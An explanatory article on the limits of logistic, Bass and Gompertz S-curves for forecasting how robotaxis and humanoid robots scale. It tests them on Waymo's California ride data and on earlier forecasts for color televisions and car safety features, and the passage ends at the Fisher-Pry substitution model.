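# Do S-curves predict how fast self-driving cars and robots reach production scale?

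## What is an S-curve, and why would a new technology follow one?

An S-curve is a growth path that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Economists, sociologists and marketing researchers have used them for most of a century to describe how seeds, machines and household goods spread. Electric motors are a clear example. *Innovation and Diffusion* (Hall, 2004) charts their share of the horsepower in American factories, which rose smoothly from about 4 percent in 1898 to a plateau of around 90 percent by about 1940.

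Forecasters now apply the same shape to self-driving cars and robots. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that early production "follows an S-curve" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout*). He was referring to the Cybercab, which Tesla designed as a robotaxi (a car that carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat), and Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, already runs robotaxis commercially. *2026 is the year of the…*, an investment newsletter from Mauldin Economics, describes their arrival as "gradually… then suddenly". Goldman Sachs analysts forecast a robotaxi market of $19 billion in the US in 2030 and roughly $415 billion worldwide in 2035.

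Few people would dispute that growth will be slow, then fast, then slow again. It is harder to predict when each phase will begin, because the S shape alone doesn't specify any dates. To estimate them, a forecaster has to choose an equation for the curve and put numbers in it.

### The logistic curve

The usual choice is the logistic:

N(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

Here N(t) is the number of adopters (or cars, or robots) at time t. K is the ceiling, the level at which the curve flattens. The midpoint t0 is the date at which N reaches half the ceiling, and r sets how steep the climb is. The curve's rate of growth is

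dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

so growth depends both on how much there already is and on how much room remains. While N is tiny the bracket is almost exactly 1, and the curve is an exponential for all practical purposes, with a doubling time of ln 2 / r. Growth is fastest at the midpoint, where it equals rK/4 a year, and the second half of the curve mirrors the first.

Take an invented fleet of robotaxis with a ceiling of 100,000 cars, r = 0.7 a year and a midpoint in year 10.

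| Year | Cars | Multiple of the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 368 | 2.01 |
| 4 | 1,477 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 5,732 | 1.96 |
| 8 | 19,782 | 1.81 |
| 10 | 50,000 | 1.51 |
| 12 | 80,218 | 1.20 |
| 14 | 94,268 | 1.06 |

For the first six years the fleet roughly doubles annually, and someone watching it would have little reason to suspect a ceiling.

A common measure of speed is the time it takes to grow from 10 percent of the ceiling to 90 percent. On a logistic, the ratio N/(K − N) grows exponentially at rate r. It rises from 1/9 to 9 over that stretch, a factor of 81, so the climb takes ln 81 / r, or about 4.4 / r, which is 6.3 years for the invented fleet. Real products vary widely. Hall reports that the clothes washer took over 40 years to go from a quarter of American households to three quarters, and the video cassette recorder took less than 10. If both followed logistics,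 r was below 0.055 per year for the washer and above 0.22 for the recorder.

Much of the logistic curve's standing in economics comes from *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957), which fitted it to the share of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed in 31 states and 132 smaller districts. The fitted growth rate, r, was 1.02 in Iowa, with a ceiling of 100 percent, and 0.51 in Alabama, with a ceiling of 80 percent. At those rates, adoption takes a little over four years to go from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling in Iowa and more than eight in Alabama. The fits were excellent, but Griliches called his curves "a summary device" and chose the logistic over another S-shaped function because it was simpler to fit and easier to interpret. He found each ceiling by trying values until the plotted data lay on a straight line, which is easy once the data have levelled off.

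### Why adoption would trace an S

Imitation produces the logistic most directly. Suppose K people might eventually adopt a product and N of them have. Each of the others runs into people at random, and a fraction N/K of those people already own it. If every such encounter has some chance of winning a convert, the chance that a given non-adopter converts within a year is proportional to N/K; call it r × N/K. Multiply by the K − N people who remain:

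dN/dt = r × (N/K) × (K − N)

This is the logistic growth equation with its terms reordered. Adoption starts slowly because there are few adopters to copy, and it slows again once most people have adopted because few are left to copy them.

The economist Edwin Mansfield tested this idea in 1961 on twelve innovations in four industries: coal, steel, brewing and railroads. Nearly all of them required buying heavy equipment, so they resemble factory robots more closely than seed corn does. *Technology diffusion* (Stokey, 2021) reports that it took between 0.9 and 15 years for half the firms in an industry to adopt an innovation, with an average of 7.8 years, and that firms copied one another faster when the investment paid back quickly and more slowly when it was large relative to their assets.

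An S-curve can also appear even if buyers don't copy each other. Buyers differ in the most they will pay for a product, so as its price steadily falls, more of them become willing to buy. Suppose the most that households would pay for a robot follows a bell curve centered on $30,000 with a standard deviation of $10,000, and the price starts at $50,000 and drops by $5,000 a year. The share willing to buy then follows an S-curve, rising from 2 percent to 7, 16, 31, 50, 69, 84 and 93 percent in successive years.

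However, Young (2006), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, points out that some combination of buyers' limits and outside conditions will reproduce any rising curve, so this explanation has no predictive power until someone has measured them. Price may also be the wrong thing to measure. Stokey describes a study of American farm tractors, whose quality-adjusted price fell most sharply before 1920, when few farmers bought one. According to the study, the later wave of buying came because wages rose steeply from the mid-1930s, which made a labor-saving machine worth having. For a robotaxi, the equivalent comparison is with the cost of a human driver.

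Learning is the remaining standard reason. Prices fall partly because people are buying, since unit cost drops as cumulative output grows (the learning curve). The product also improves as users find its faults, and each round of buyers makes the next round's decision easier. Hall stresses that a new technology is often only slightly better than the old one when it first appears, which is a good reason for adoption to start slowly. The old technology may also improve in response to the competition, as sailing ships did in the nineteenth century. Learning mostly explains why adoption speeds up. Adoption flattens for a different reason, usually because most people who want the product already have it.

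The logistic formula includes none of these causes, and its only input is time. Griliches later wrote that he was "not entirely happy" with that. In an appendix to his thesis, he had tried an alternative in which adoption depended directly on profitability, which rose as hybrids improved and seed became cheaper.

The sociologist Everett Rogers gave a broader explanation of why adoption is fast or slow in *Diffusion of Innovations*. Hall lists his five attributes: the product's advantage over what it replaces, its fit with how people already do things, its complexity, how easily people can try it, and how easily they can judge the result. People can try a robotaxi by taking one ride, but a factory manager considering a humanoid robot faces a longer and more expensive trial.

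### The Bass and Gompertz curves

The pure imitation story has an awkward gap at the beginning. If nobody owns the product, there is nobody to copy, and sales stay at zero forever. Frank Bass closed the gap in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) by letting some people buy on their own initiative:

dN/dt = (p + qN/K)(K − N)

The coefficient p is the yearly rate at which a non-adopter buys regardless of what others do, and q is the strength of imitation. Starting from zero, the solution is

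N(t) = K × (1 − exp(−(p + q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) × exp(−(p + q)t))

If p is zero, the growth equation becomes the logistic equation, with q in place of r. If q is zero, the curve is no longer an S, because adoption is fastest on the first day and slows from then on. Young proves that this holds however much people differ in how long they delay. Delay alone slows adoption but never produces a takeoff, the point at which sales first turn sharply upward.

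Bass tested the model on eleven consumer durables and used it to forecast sales of color televisions. *The Bass Model*, by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, gives a smaller example, a room temperature control unit with p = 0.1, q = 0.41 and a market of 16 million. In year 1 there is nobody to imitate, so sales are 0.1 × 16 million = 1.6 million. In year 2 a tenth of the market owns one, so the buying rate rises to 0.1 + 0.41 × 0.1 = 0.141. Applied to the 14.4 million people who remain, that rate gives sales of 2.03 million. Sales rise to 2.39 million in year 3 and 2.54 million in year 4, then fall to 2.38 million in year 5 because the number of remaining buyers is now shrinking faster than the buying rate is growing.

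That value of p is high. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of marketing research notes, gives an average of 0.001 for developed countries. In the continuous version of the model, sales peak at time ln(q/p) / (p + q), which for the control unit is 2.8 years after launch. If q stays at 0.41 but p is 0.001, the peak comes after 14.6 years. The timing of the peak therefore depends heavily on how many people buy before there is anyone to imitate, and a new product's maker has very little data on that.

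The Gompertz curve is a lopsided alternative:

N(t) = K × exp(−exp(−b(t − tm)))

A Gompertz curve grows fastest at time tm, when N has reached only 37 percent of the ceiling (K divided by e). Growing from 37 to 90 percent of the ceiling takes 2.7 times as long as growing from 10 to 37 percent. Young notes that a 1980 reanalysis found Gompertz curves fit Griliches's corn data better than logistic curves do. If a fleet grows fastest when it has 10,000 cars, a logistic curve predicts that it will end up at 20,000, while a Gompertz curve predicts about 27,000.

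Young's work also provides a test that doesn't require estimating the ceiling. If people adopt by imitation, as in the Bass model, the percentage growth rate must fall from the start, whatever the mix of people. If they instead wait to see good results from earlier adopters, new adoption can speed up faster than any exponential for a while. So a fleet whose percentage growth keeps rising is not on a logistic or Bass curve, at least not yet.

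### Three curves with one name

The S-curves described so far track adoption, meaning how many people or firms use a technology. Engineers and executives also use "S-curve" for two other relationships. One is a factory's production ramp, the rise in its output from the first unit to the planned rate, which is what Musk meant. The other is the relationship between a technology's performance and the effort engineers have put into it. Gains are large once engineers find an approach that works, then get smaller as the technology nears its limits. *A Dynamic Model of Technology Diffusion* (Lyneis, 1993) uses separate curves for technical progress, the fall of cost with experience, and diffusion, with price and performance affecting how readily the market accepts a product.

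| | Vertical axis | Horizontal axis | What sets the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | users, or units in use | time | how many people want it and may have it |
| Production ramp | units built per week | time | the capacity of the plant |
| Performance | a measure such as miles between failures | research and testing effort | the limits of the approach |

It is easy to mistake evidence about one of these for evidence about another, and the mistake usually favors optimism. If a factory's output follows an S-curve and production has started, it may be sound to conclude that the steep part is near. But we can't infer from that whether cities will allow the cars or passengers will pay for them.

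An S-curve for cars in service can contradict an S-curve for factory output. If the invented fleet of 100,000 grows along a logistic curve, the number of cars added each year peaks at 17,500 around year 10 and falls to about 5,200 by year 14, not counting replacements for worn-out cars. A factory sized for the peak would be mostly idle four years later. If factory output follows an S-curve instead and levels off, the fleet keeps growing by the same number of cars each year until scrapping catches up with production. A forecaster who draws an S-curve for "robotaxis" therefore needs to specify which quantity it shows.

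The performance curve bears even less directly on how soon a technology reaches production scale, because it plots performance against effort rather than time. If a company doubles its testing, it moves along the curve twice as fast. And a machine can improve tenfold with no effect on adoption if it is still too unreliable for a regulator or an insurer to accept.

### What counts as production scale

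Production scale here means sustained output or operation at a stated commercial volume. The volume has to be stated because the volumes that could count as production scale differ so widely.

The car industry measures production in units built per year. Tesla aimed to build 5,000 Model 3 sedans a week by December 2017, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that it reached that rate in the summer of 2018. Over a full year, that rate would produce 260,000 cars. Units built per year is also a natural measure for Optimus and the Cybercab, but it would include vehicles that are not in use.

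Fleet size counts the cars in service. Ride counts measure how much passengers use them, and can grow without new cars if each car works longer hours or waits less between fares. Waymo aimed to reach a million rides a week by the end of 2026, according to Mauldin Economics, but FutureSearch's *Waymo Profitability Forecast* (2026) said in August that the target was slipping. Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California* instead follows the miles that passengers travel, which stayed under half a million a month until mid-2024 and reached nearly five million by September 2025. Miles give more weight to long suburban trips and leave out the empty driving between passengers unless it is deliberately included. Revenue, Goldman Sachs's measure, changes with fares as well as with use.

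Fleet size and rides are probably the two most informative measures for robotaxis. For humanoid robots, it makes sense to count units delivered to paying customers as well as units built, since a manufacturer can be its own first user. Musk, for example, planned to have early Optimus robots work in Tesla's own factories.

### Where robotaxis depart from the model

Bass had in mind households that each decide once whether to buy a television. Robotaxi passengers buy rides in cars that belong to an operator, so a passenger who recommends the service to friends lengthens the wait for a car without adding one to the road. Hall also connects the S shape to adopters rarely turning back, since they can't recover the money and time they spent on switching. Robotaxi passengers spend almost nothing on switching and can take an ordinary taxi the next day. Imitation may well describe how demand for rides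 spreads, but it doesn't describe how a handful of companies decide to buy cars.

This would matter less if supply kept up with demand, as it did for hybrid corn. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, observed that seed was not the limiting factor in most places after the first few years. The curves there therefore traced farmers' willingness to plant it. The supply of robotaxis looks more limited. The consultancy BCG estimates in *Here at last the evolution of the robotaxi* that operators add only 250 to 300 cars a year once they are running in a city. At the current pace, they need at least three years to cover a third of their target area in a typical US city and six to ten to cover 80 percent, although BCG expects those times to shorten as the technology improves. The target area is only about a fifth of a typical spread-out urban area.

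If an operator adds a constant number of cars per year in each city, its fleet there grows in a straight line, and growth in the national total comes largely from opening more cities. If it opens five cities a year and adds 275 cars a year in each, its fleet would be 1,375 after one year, then 4,125, 8,250, 13,750 and 20,625. The fleet triples, then doubles, then grows by 67 and 50 percent, which looks much like the early part of an S-curve on a chart. But this growth involves no imitation, its doubling time lengthens from the start, and it has no ceiling, even though a logistic curve fitted to those five points would have one.

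Car factories also don't seem to be limiting robotaxis for now. FutureSearch counted fifteen US cities with Waymo service in August 2026. At BCG's pace of growth, those cities would together need 3,750 to 4,500 new cars a year, less than one week of Model 3 production at the 2018 rate.

The other departure is that self-driving cars need permission to operate, which they get place by place. Hybrid corn also spread region by region, because breeders had to develop suitable seed for each one. Iowa reached a tenth of its ceiling around 1936 and Alabama around 1948. Griliches warned that a sum of logistic curves is not usually logistic, though it comes close when the parts develop similarly. Cities that open years apart, under different rules and in different weather, may not be similar enough for their total to follow a logistic curve.

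Regulatory permission also changes the ceiling, which the basic Bass model holds fixed, as Lilien and colleagues note. A regulator can raise it quickly. FutureSearch reports that in August 2026 California's utilities commission cleared Waymo to expand across 18 counties. The ceiling can fall just as quickly. Cruise, Waymo's rival in San Francisco, won full approval there in August 2023 but had stopped operating by the end of the year because of safety and regulatory problems.

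## Can early data show where the curve will level off?

Early data can show how fast a logistic curve is growing, but usually not where it will level off. Until growth has clearly slowed, curves with very different ceilings look almost the same, and small fluctuations in the data determine which one fits best. Estimates of the ceiling improve after the midpoint, when half of the growth has happened.

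### Why different ceilings share an early path

We can compare three ceilings for the invented robotaxi fleet from the last section, which starts with 91 cars and has r = 0.7 a year.

| Year | Ceiling of 20,000 | Ceiling of 100,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91 | 91 | 91 |
| 2 | 364 | 368 | 369 |
| 4 | 1,400 | 1,477 | 1,496 |
| 6 | 4,676 | 5,732 | 6,039 |
| 8 | 11,061 | 19,782 | 24,047 |
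| 10 | 16,677 | 50,000 | 90,842 |

In year 4 the largest fleet is 7 percent ahead of the smallest, although its ceiling is fifty times as high. In practice the gap would be even smaller, because the forecaster also has to estimate the growth rate, r. If r is 0.683 instead of 0.7, the fleet with a ceiling of a million also grows from 91 cars to 1,400 in four years, and throughout that time it stays within 14 cars of the fleet that will level off at 20,000.

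Early data can't reliably show where the curve will level off, because the ceiling only slightly lowers the growth rate at first. On a logistic S-curve, the percentage growth rate is r(1 − N/K), where r is the starting rate, N is the fleet size and K is the ceiling. If r is 70 percent a year, the rate is still 66.5 percent when the fleet reaches 5 percent of its ceiling. That drop is too small to notice in monthly counts that vary by 10 percent.

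*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) divides an S-curve into a growth term and a damping term. Early data provide information about the growth term but very little about the damping term. The paper cites an analysis of a similar growth model in which the data constrain the growth rate but not the ceiling until around the midpoint, after which the reverse is true.

Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if unlimited data would reveal its value. The ceiling of a logistic curve is identifiable, since three perfect observations are enough to calculate it. *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting* (2025) proves that a more flexible version of the logistic is identifiable too. But identifiability doesn't guarantee a precise estimate from real data. According to *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*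 (2026), parameters can stay uncertain even when the fitted curve follows the observations closely.

The calculation from three perfect observations also requires the curve to be logistic, and better measurement can't remove that requirement. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of an S-curve that grows as a pure exponential until it reaches half its ceiling and only then starts to slow. You couldn't tell where this curve ends from even infinitely many perfect observations of the first half. Fitting a logistic to them would still produce a ceiling, but any certainty about that ceiling would be spurious.

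They also simulate two epidemics in a population made up of a small group (10 percent) and a large one (90 percent). In one epidemic, most of the large group is immune. In the other, the whole large group is susceptible, but the infection takes ten days to incubate in its members. The two case counts match for 18 days and then diverge sharply. The market for a new product has much the same structure if early adopters differ from everyone else. Robotaxi ridership in San Francisco in 2023 may be a poor guide to demand in Sacramento.

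### How far off the fits are

One way to measure the error in an estimated ceiling is to generate data from a known curve, add noise, and check how closely a fit recovers the true ceiling. Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis ran about 35,000 such fits for *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994). They tabulated the error in each parameter against the noise in the data and the length of history available. According to Modis's *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), if the data cover about half the curve and each point is uncertain by about 10 percent, the estimated ceiling has an error of plus or minus 20 percent at 95 percent confidence.

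That would be good enough for many purposes. But the simulated data came from logistic curves, so the study measures the effect of noise, not the risk of choosing the wrong equation. The rule is also somewhat circular, because a forecaster can't tell whether the data cover half the curve without knowing the ceiling.

In a 2020 simulation that Sandberg and colleagues cite, Constance Crozier took noisy points from a known S-curve and refitted the curve by least squares as each new point arrived. The fits were very bad during the exponential phase and still wrong in the steep middle part, with more than 40 points available. They settled on the right curve only once the data had begun to level off.

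The errors also tend to go in one direction. Modis, who estimates that he has fitted logistic curves to between 15,000 and 20,000 historical series, warns that every fitting program is biased toward a low ceiling, and that noise makes the bias worse. He compensates by fitting several times with different weights on the data and keeping the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 percent too low ten years later. (Modis counts this as bad luck, since it was within the error he expected.)

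Marketing researchers Van den Bulte and Lilien found the same bias in the Bass model in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (1997). They noticed that the estimated ceiling in published studies was often close to the number of people who had already adopted. They then refitted the model to twelve innovations, adding later observations step by step. On average, when the observed number of adopters rose by 10 percent, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5 percent.

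They also simulated data for which the Bass model was exactly right, and the estimates drifted by about the same amount. So the drift doesn't necessarily mean that the model is wrong for those products. In realistic conditions, the estimates of the ceiling and of p, the rate at which people buy unprompted, can be 20 percent too low, and the estimate of q, the strength of imitation, can be 30 percent too high. In the last section's example, with p = 0.001 and q = 0.41, errors of that size would bring the forecast peak in sales forward from 14.6 years to 12.2. Adding parameters to make the model more realistic increased the drift for the six innovations on which they tried it.

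However, *The impact of heterogeneity and ill-conditioning on diffusion model parameter estimates*, a 2002 follow-up that also used simulations and twelve real data sets, found that the direction of the bias depends on the shape of the data. When adoption has a longer late tail than the Bass model allows, the estimated ceiling falls as more data arrive. Forecasters can't tell in advance how long the late tail will be, so they can't safely raise every early estimate by a standard amount.

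### When a slowdown is not a ceiling

Percentage growth can fall and then hold steady at the lower rate, so even a clear fall doesn't show that the curve is nearing its midpoint.

In *Predictability* (2020), Castro, Ares and colleagues studied this problem in Spain's first COVID-19 wave. Their model adds lockdown to a standard epidemic model, with people entering confinement at one rate and leaving it at another. The curve of active cases bends whether confinement is tight or loose. If it is tight enough, infections peak and decline. If it is too loose, growth slows for a while and then settles into a slower exponential, which continues until the epidemic runs short of people to infect.

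A model fitted to Spain's daily COVID-19 cases up to March 29, 2020, about two weeks into the national lockdown, matched the past well, but its plausible futures ranged from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth. Only 26 percent of them included a peak caused by the lockdown. The actual peak came around April 18, after Spain had closed all nonessential businesses on March 30. The forecast assumed the earlier rules, so the actual peak doesn't show that the 26 percent was wrong.

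When Castro and colleagues replaced the Spanish figures with error-free data from their own model, the forecasts still diverged. The rates they chose for that simulation imply that the epidemic kept growing, with its doubling time lengthening from 1.7 days to about 31, yet the fit gave a 3 percent chance that the lockdown had brought it under control. Adding more data did not always narrow the range of forecasts. They also note that logistic and Gompertz curves can't represent growth that slows without stopping, so fitting one rules out that outcome in advance.

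The epidemic's numbers don't apply to robotaxis, but the same reasoning does. An operator that runs short of cars or has to wait for a permit may grow more slowly for a year and then speed up again, so a slowdown doesn't necessarily mean that the curve is leveling off.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted S-curves to measurements by METR, an AI evaluation organization, of the length of tasks AI systems can complete. It projected an inflection point in the near future and a plateau soon afterward, but acknowledged that its model had a plateau "baked into" it unless there were significant breakthroughs. The next AI model released exceeded the forecast, and Astral Codex Ten's essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026) lists the paper's projection among cases where forecasters predicted a slowdown too early.

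### A test on Waymo's California rides

Waymo's rides in California are a good test because the state publishes monthly data and enough time has passed to check a forecast. Suppose someone in spring 2025 wanted to know where the monthly total would level off.

The figures come from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). Its *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* lists what operators must file each quarter, and shows that they may redact fields they consider confidential and that some reports were later corrected. Visual Capitalist's *Visualizing Waymo's Rise In Ridership* has a monthly table from August 2023 to March 2025. The table is secondhand, but its totals exactly match those from Platform Aeronaut, a site that compiles the commission's files, for every month from December 2023 on. The values for September and November 2023 come only from the Visual Capitalist table.

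Three equally spaced values are enough to calculate a logistic ceiling. On a logistic curve, 1/N − 1/K shrinks by the same factor over every interval of the same length. For values y1, y2 and y3 that means

(1/y2 − 1/K)² = (1/y1 − 1/K)(1/y3 − 1/K)

and solving for K gives

K = y2(y2(y1 + y3) − 2·y1·y3) / (y2² − y1·y3)

The formula gives a usable ceiling only if y2² is larger than y1·y3, which means the quantity grew by a smaller factor in the second interval than in the first. Waymo's monthly rides meet this condition. They rose from 83,851 in March 2024 to 354,124 in September and 708,180 in March 2025, growing by a factor of 4.2 and then 2.0. The formula gives a ceiling of about 867,000 rides a month.

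Starting a few months earlier gives very different answers, even though all three fits end in the same month.

| Months used | Rides | Ceiling | Midpoint | Forecast for September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2024, Sep 2024, Mar 2025 | 83,851; 354,124; 708,180 | 867,000 | October 2024 | 867,000 |
| Nov 2023, Jul 2024, Mar 2025 | 56,905; 250,752; 708,180 | 1.24 million | February 2025 | 1.21 million |
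| Sep 2023, Jun 2024, Mar 2025 | 38,473; 188,847; 708,180 | 1.94 million | June 2025 | 1.83 million |

Waymo's monthly rides passed the lowest ceiling after two months, reaching 875,592 in May 2025. CleanTechnica's *Waymo at Nearly 1 Million Paid Trips a Month in California* also reported that total in rounded form. Rides passed the middle ceiling in November 2025 and reached 1,528,823 in September 2026, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. For that month, the lowest forecast was 43 percent too low, the middle one 21 percent too low and the highest 20 percent too high. The highest ceiling may still be right, or much too low.

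Ignoring the slowdown would have produced a worse forecast. Rides doubled in the six months to March 2025. At that rate, they would have doubled three more times by September 2026, to about 5.7 million, nearly four times the actual figure. A forecaster should therefore have taken the slowdown into account, but the early data weren't enough to estimate reliably the level at which growth would stop. Growth slowed a good deal more in 2026, partly because Waymo stopped using freeways for over two months.

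Three-point fits exaggerate noise because they have too few points to average out errors. In the third fit, raising the June 2024 figure by 10 percent cuts the ceiling to 1.3 million. Lowering it by 10 percent raises the ceiling to 7.5 million, and lowering it by 13 percent leaves the fit with no ceiling. A fit to every month would be steadier, but it would still assume that the curve is logistic.

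That assumption matters a lot here. A Gompertz curve, which approaches its ceiling more slowly, also passes exactly through the same three sets of points. Its ceilings are 1.35 million, 8 million and 466 million rides a month. The last would mean about a dozen rides a month for every Californian, which is absurd, but the three data points don't rule it out.

"Noise" here includes accurate counts that depart from the trend. In June 2025 Waymo's rides fell by a third, to 583,262, because the company suspended operations during protests and vandalism in Los Angeles and San Francisco, as the blogger Brandon Donnelly explains. A forecaster who fitted a curve to June 2024, December 2024 and June 2025 would have found a ceiling of 585,000 and concluded that growth was over. Rides were back up to 778,812 in July. Modis makes the same point about the Nobel Prizes, which nobody received in some of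 the war years. Those zeros are accurate, but they are still far from the trend that the curve is meant to fit.

The estimates also didn't settle as more data came in. With the same six-month spacing, the estimated ceiling was 867,000 using data to March 2025, 1.25 million using data to September 2025, about 2.6 million using data to March 2026, and 1.6 million using data to September 2026. (The March 2026 count may be slightly low because of redactions.) The estimate tripled and then fell by more than a third, while rides only slightly more than doubled.

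### What narrows the range

The most useful addition is information from outside the series. Sandberg and colleagues tested the value of knowing the growth rate by drawing five noisy points from before the midpoint of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. Over 500 trials, the estimated ceiling averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. I would not lean on this too heavily

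The method began by assuming that the ceiling was equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2, and the average of that range, 1, happens to be the right answer. Estimates from single trials are also far more uncertain than they appear from the averages.

An independent estimate of the ceiling is more useful. For robotaxis, the size of the existing ride-hailing market could serve as that estimate. Donnelly, citing the CPUC, puts Uber and Lyft's combined total in California at 300 to 320 million trips a year, or 25 to 27 million a month. Waymo's September 2026 rides equal about 6 percent of that monthly total.

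If Waymo's rides had leveled off at the fitted ceiling of 867,000 a month, they would have made up about 3 percent of the market. The cause would almost certainly have been a shortage of cars, permits or suitable roads rather than riders, and those limits can change. Hubbard reports that with the state's August 2026 approval, the area covered by Waymo's California filings grew from 1,796 census tracts to 6,298 in one quarter, though Waymo says it will expand into the new territory gradually.

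However, knowing the size of the market isn't enough to produce a good forecast. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 26 million rides a month, fitted to the September 2024 and March 2025 figures, predicts 4.9 million rides for September 2026, more than three times the actual number. At 3 percent of its ceiling, a logistic curve is still almost exponential, so it overshoots just as the exponential forecast does. Sandberg and colleagues discuss a rule of thumb that predictions become reliable once growth has passed a third of the ceiling, which in California would be nearly 9 million rides a month. They would trust the rule only where the ceiling comes from independent evidence.

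The market total isn't a firm upper limit either, since cheaper rides could attract people who now drive themselves. A forecaster would do better to estimate several limits separately and judge which one growth will reach first. One such limit is the number of cars an operator can put on the road multiplied by the rides each can give.

A forecast should give a range for the ceiling, K, rather than a single curve, and the range should extend further above the central estimate than below it. The three-point formula works with 1/K, so errors of equal size in either direction there become a modest error on the low side of K and a much larger one on the high side. In March 2025 the ceiling could hardly have been much below the 708,180 rides Waymo was already giving, but it could have been many times higher. The range also needs a stated confidence level. Modis warns that "±10 percent" usually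 refers to 68 percent confidence, which means the forecast will miss by more than 10 percent nearly one time in three.

A probability can be useful even when the range of forecasts is very wide. Castro and colleagues argue that a 26 percent chance of a peak was reason enough for Spain to tighten its lockdown. A city planning curb space, or a supplier deciding whether to build a new production line, could likewise use the probability that rides will pass two million a month by a given date. They could then update it with each quarter's figures.

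## How have S-curve forecasts fared for earlier technologies?

S-curve forecasts have a mixed record. Most of the successful ones predicted growth that a slow, measurable process had already determined, such as the rate at which Americans replace their cars. Others failed, some by a factor of ten, because forecasters misjudged the ceiling or the growth rate, or assumed that a promising start would lead to full adoption.

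Only forecasts made before the outcome count as evidence here. A logistic curve has three adjustable parameters and will closely fit almost any series that rises and then flattens, so a good fit made afterwards shows little beyond that general shape.

*A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* contains both kinds of evidence. Bass's model gave good figures for the size and date of the sales peak for eleven durables, but those were sales that had already happened. The color television forecast was a real one. From a few early years of sales, Bass predicted a peak of 6.7 million sets in 1968. American sales did level off around then, at roughly six million a year, and they fell in 1970. (The article came out in January 1969, but Bass had made the forecast while sales were still climbing.)

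The forecast was good, but the United States was in recession in 1970, which would have hurt sales anyway. Sales were also well above their 1968 level by 1972. The Bass model covers only first purchases, but factories also supply replacements and second sets. A manufacturer who assumed that sales would never exceed their 1968 level would have been short of capacity within four years.

### Safety features in American cars

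The best-documented successes are forecasts of how quickly new safety features will spread through the cars on the road, made by the Highway Loss Data Institute, a nonprofit that analyzes American insurance data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Automakers accelerate push to make vehicles safer* (2019) published some of those forecasts for 2023. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) gives estimates of what happened.

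| Feature | Forecast for 2023, made in 2019 | Estimate for 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Rear cameras | more than 50% | 57% |
| Front automatic emergency braking | 24% | 28% |
| Curve-adaptive headlights | 10% | 7% |

The braking forecast is the most impressive because it called for a nearly fivefold rise in five years, from about 5 percent of vehicles in 2018, and missed by four percentage points. However, the outcomes are also estimates. The institute knows which models offered a feature as an option, but it uses data from 13 manufacturers to estimate how many buyers chose it. An error in that estimate could affect both the forecast and the outcome, and comparing the two would not reveal it.

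Much of the forecasts' success comes from their method. Analysts sort the fleet by model year, then estimate how many new vehicles people will register and how many vehicles of each age will leave the fleet. Separately, they fit an S-curve to the share of vehicles with the feature. They use a cumulative bell curve, which is close in shape to a logistic, and fix its ceiling at 100 percent.

Much of the 2023 fleet was already on the road in 2019, and the equipment on new cars was unusually easy to predict. Federal rules had required rear cameras since May 2018, and twenty automakers had promised to put automatic braking on nearly all their vehicles by the production year starting in September 2022. Forecasters therefore didn't have to guess whether buyers would imitate one another.

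Fleet turnover also limits how fast any feature can spread. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2012) estimated that even if every new car had forward collision warning from the 2013 model year, the feature would not reach 95 percent of registered vehicles until 2034.

The institute's long-range dates have been less stable. The next table shows when it expected each feature to reach 95 percent of registered vehicles. The middle column comes from the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2015).

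| Feature | Forecast in 2012 | Forecast in 2015 | Forecast in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic stability control | 2029 | 2032 | 2034 |
| Front crash warning or braking | 2049 | 2045 | 2044* |
| Adaptive headlights | not included | 2045 | after 2050* |

*These two count vehicles that have the feature. The other dates also count vehicles whose buyers could have ordered it but may not have.

Stability control should have been the easiest technology to forecast, because regulators have required it on all new light vehicles since September 2011. Yet the forecast date slipped by five years between 2012 and 2024, probably in part because cars are lasting longer. The 2012 forecast assumed that old vehicles would leave the fleet at the same rate as in the past, while the later ones allow for a slower rate.

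The delay appears late in the curve. Stability control was available on 27 percent of vehicles in 2010 and 47 percent in 2014. A logistic curve through those two points gives 86 percent in 2023, when the actual figure was 80 percent, and 95 percent in 2028.

The forecast date for crash warning, by contrast, moved five years earlier, even though the 2024 figure uses a stricter count. In 2010 crash warning was available on about 1 percent of vehicles, and a forecaster extrapolating from that could not have known that sensors would get cheaper or that automakers would make a joint promise.

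The forecast that clearly failed was the one for adaptive headlights, which swivel as the car turns. They arrived in 2004 and were standard on 15 percent of new models by the 2015 model year, but that share then fell until 2020. The Highway Loss Data Institute suggests that ordinary LED headlights had become good enough to earn the top safety rating without swiveling, and doubts that adaptive headlights will ever reach 95 percent. An S-curve with a built-in ceiling of 100 percent can't represent a product that loses share to a simpler one.

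### Substitution curves

The habit of assuming a 100 percent ceiling owes a lot to John Fisher and Robert Pry, two General Electric researchers who published a model of technological substitution in 1971. If f is the new technology's share of the market, their equation is

f / (1 − f) = exp(b(t − t0))

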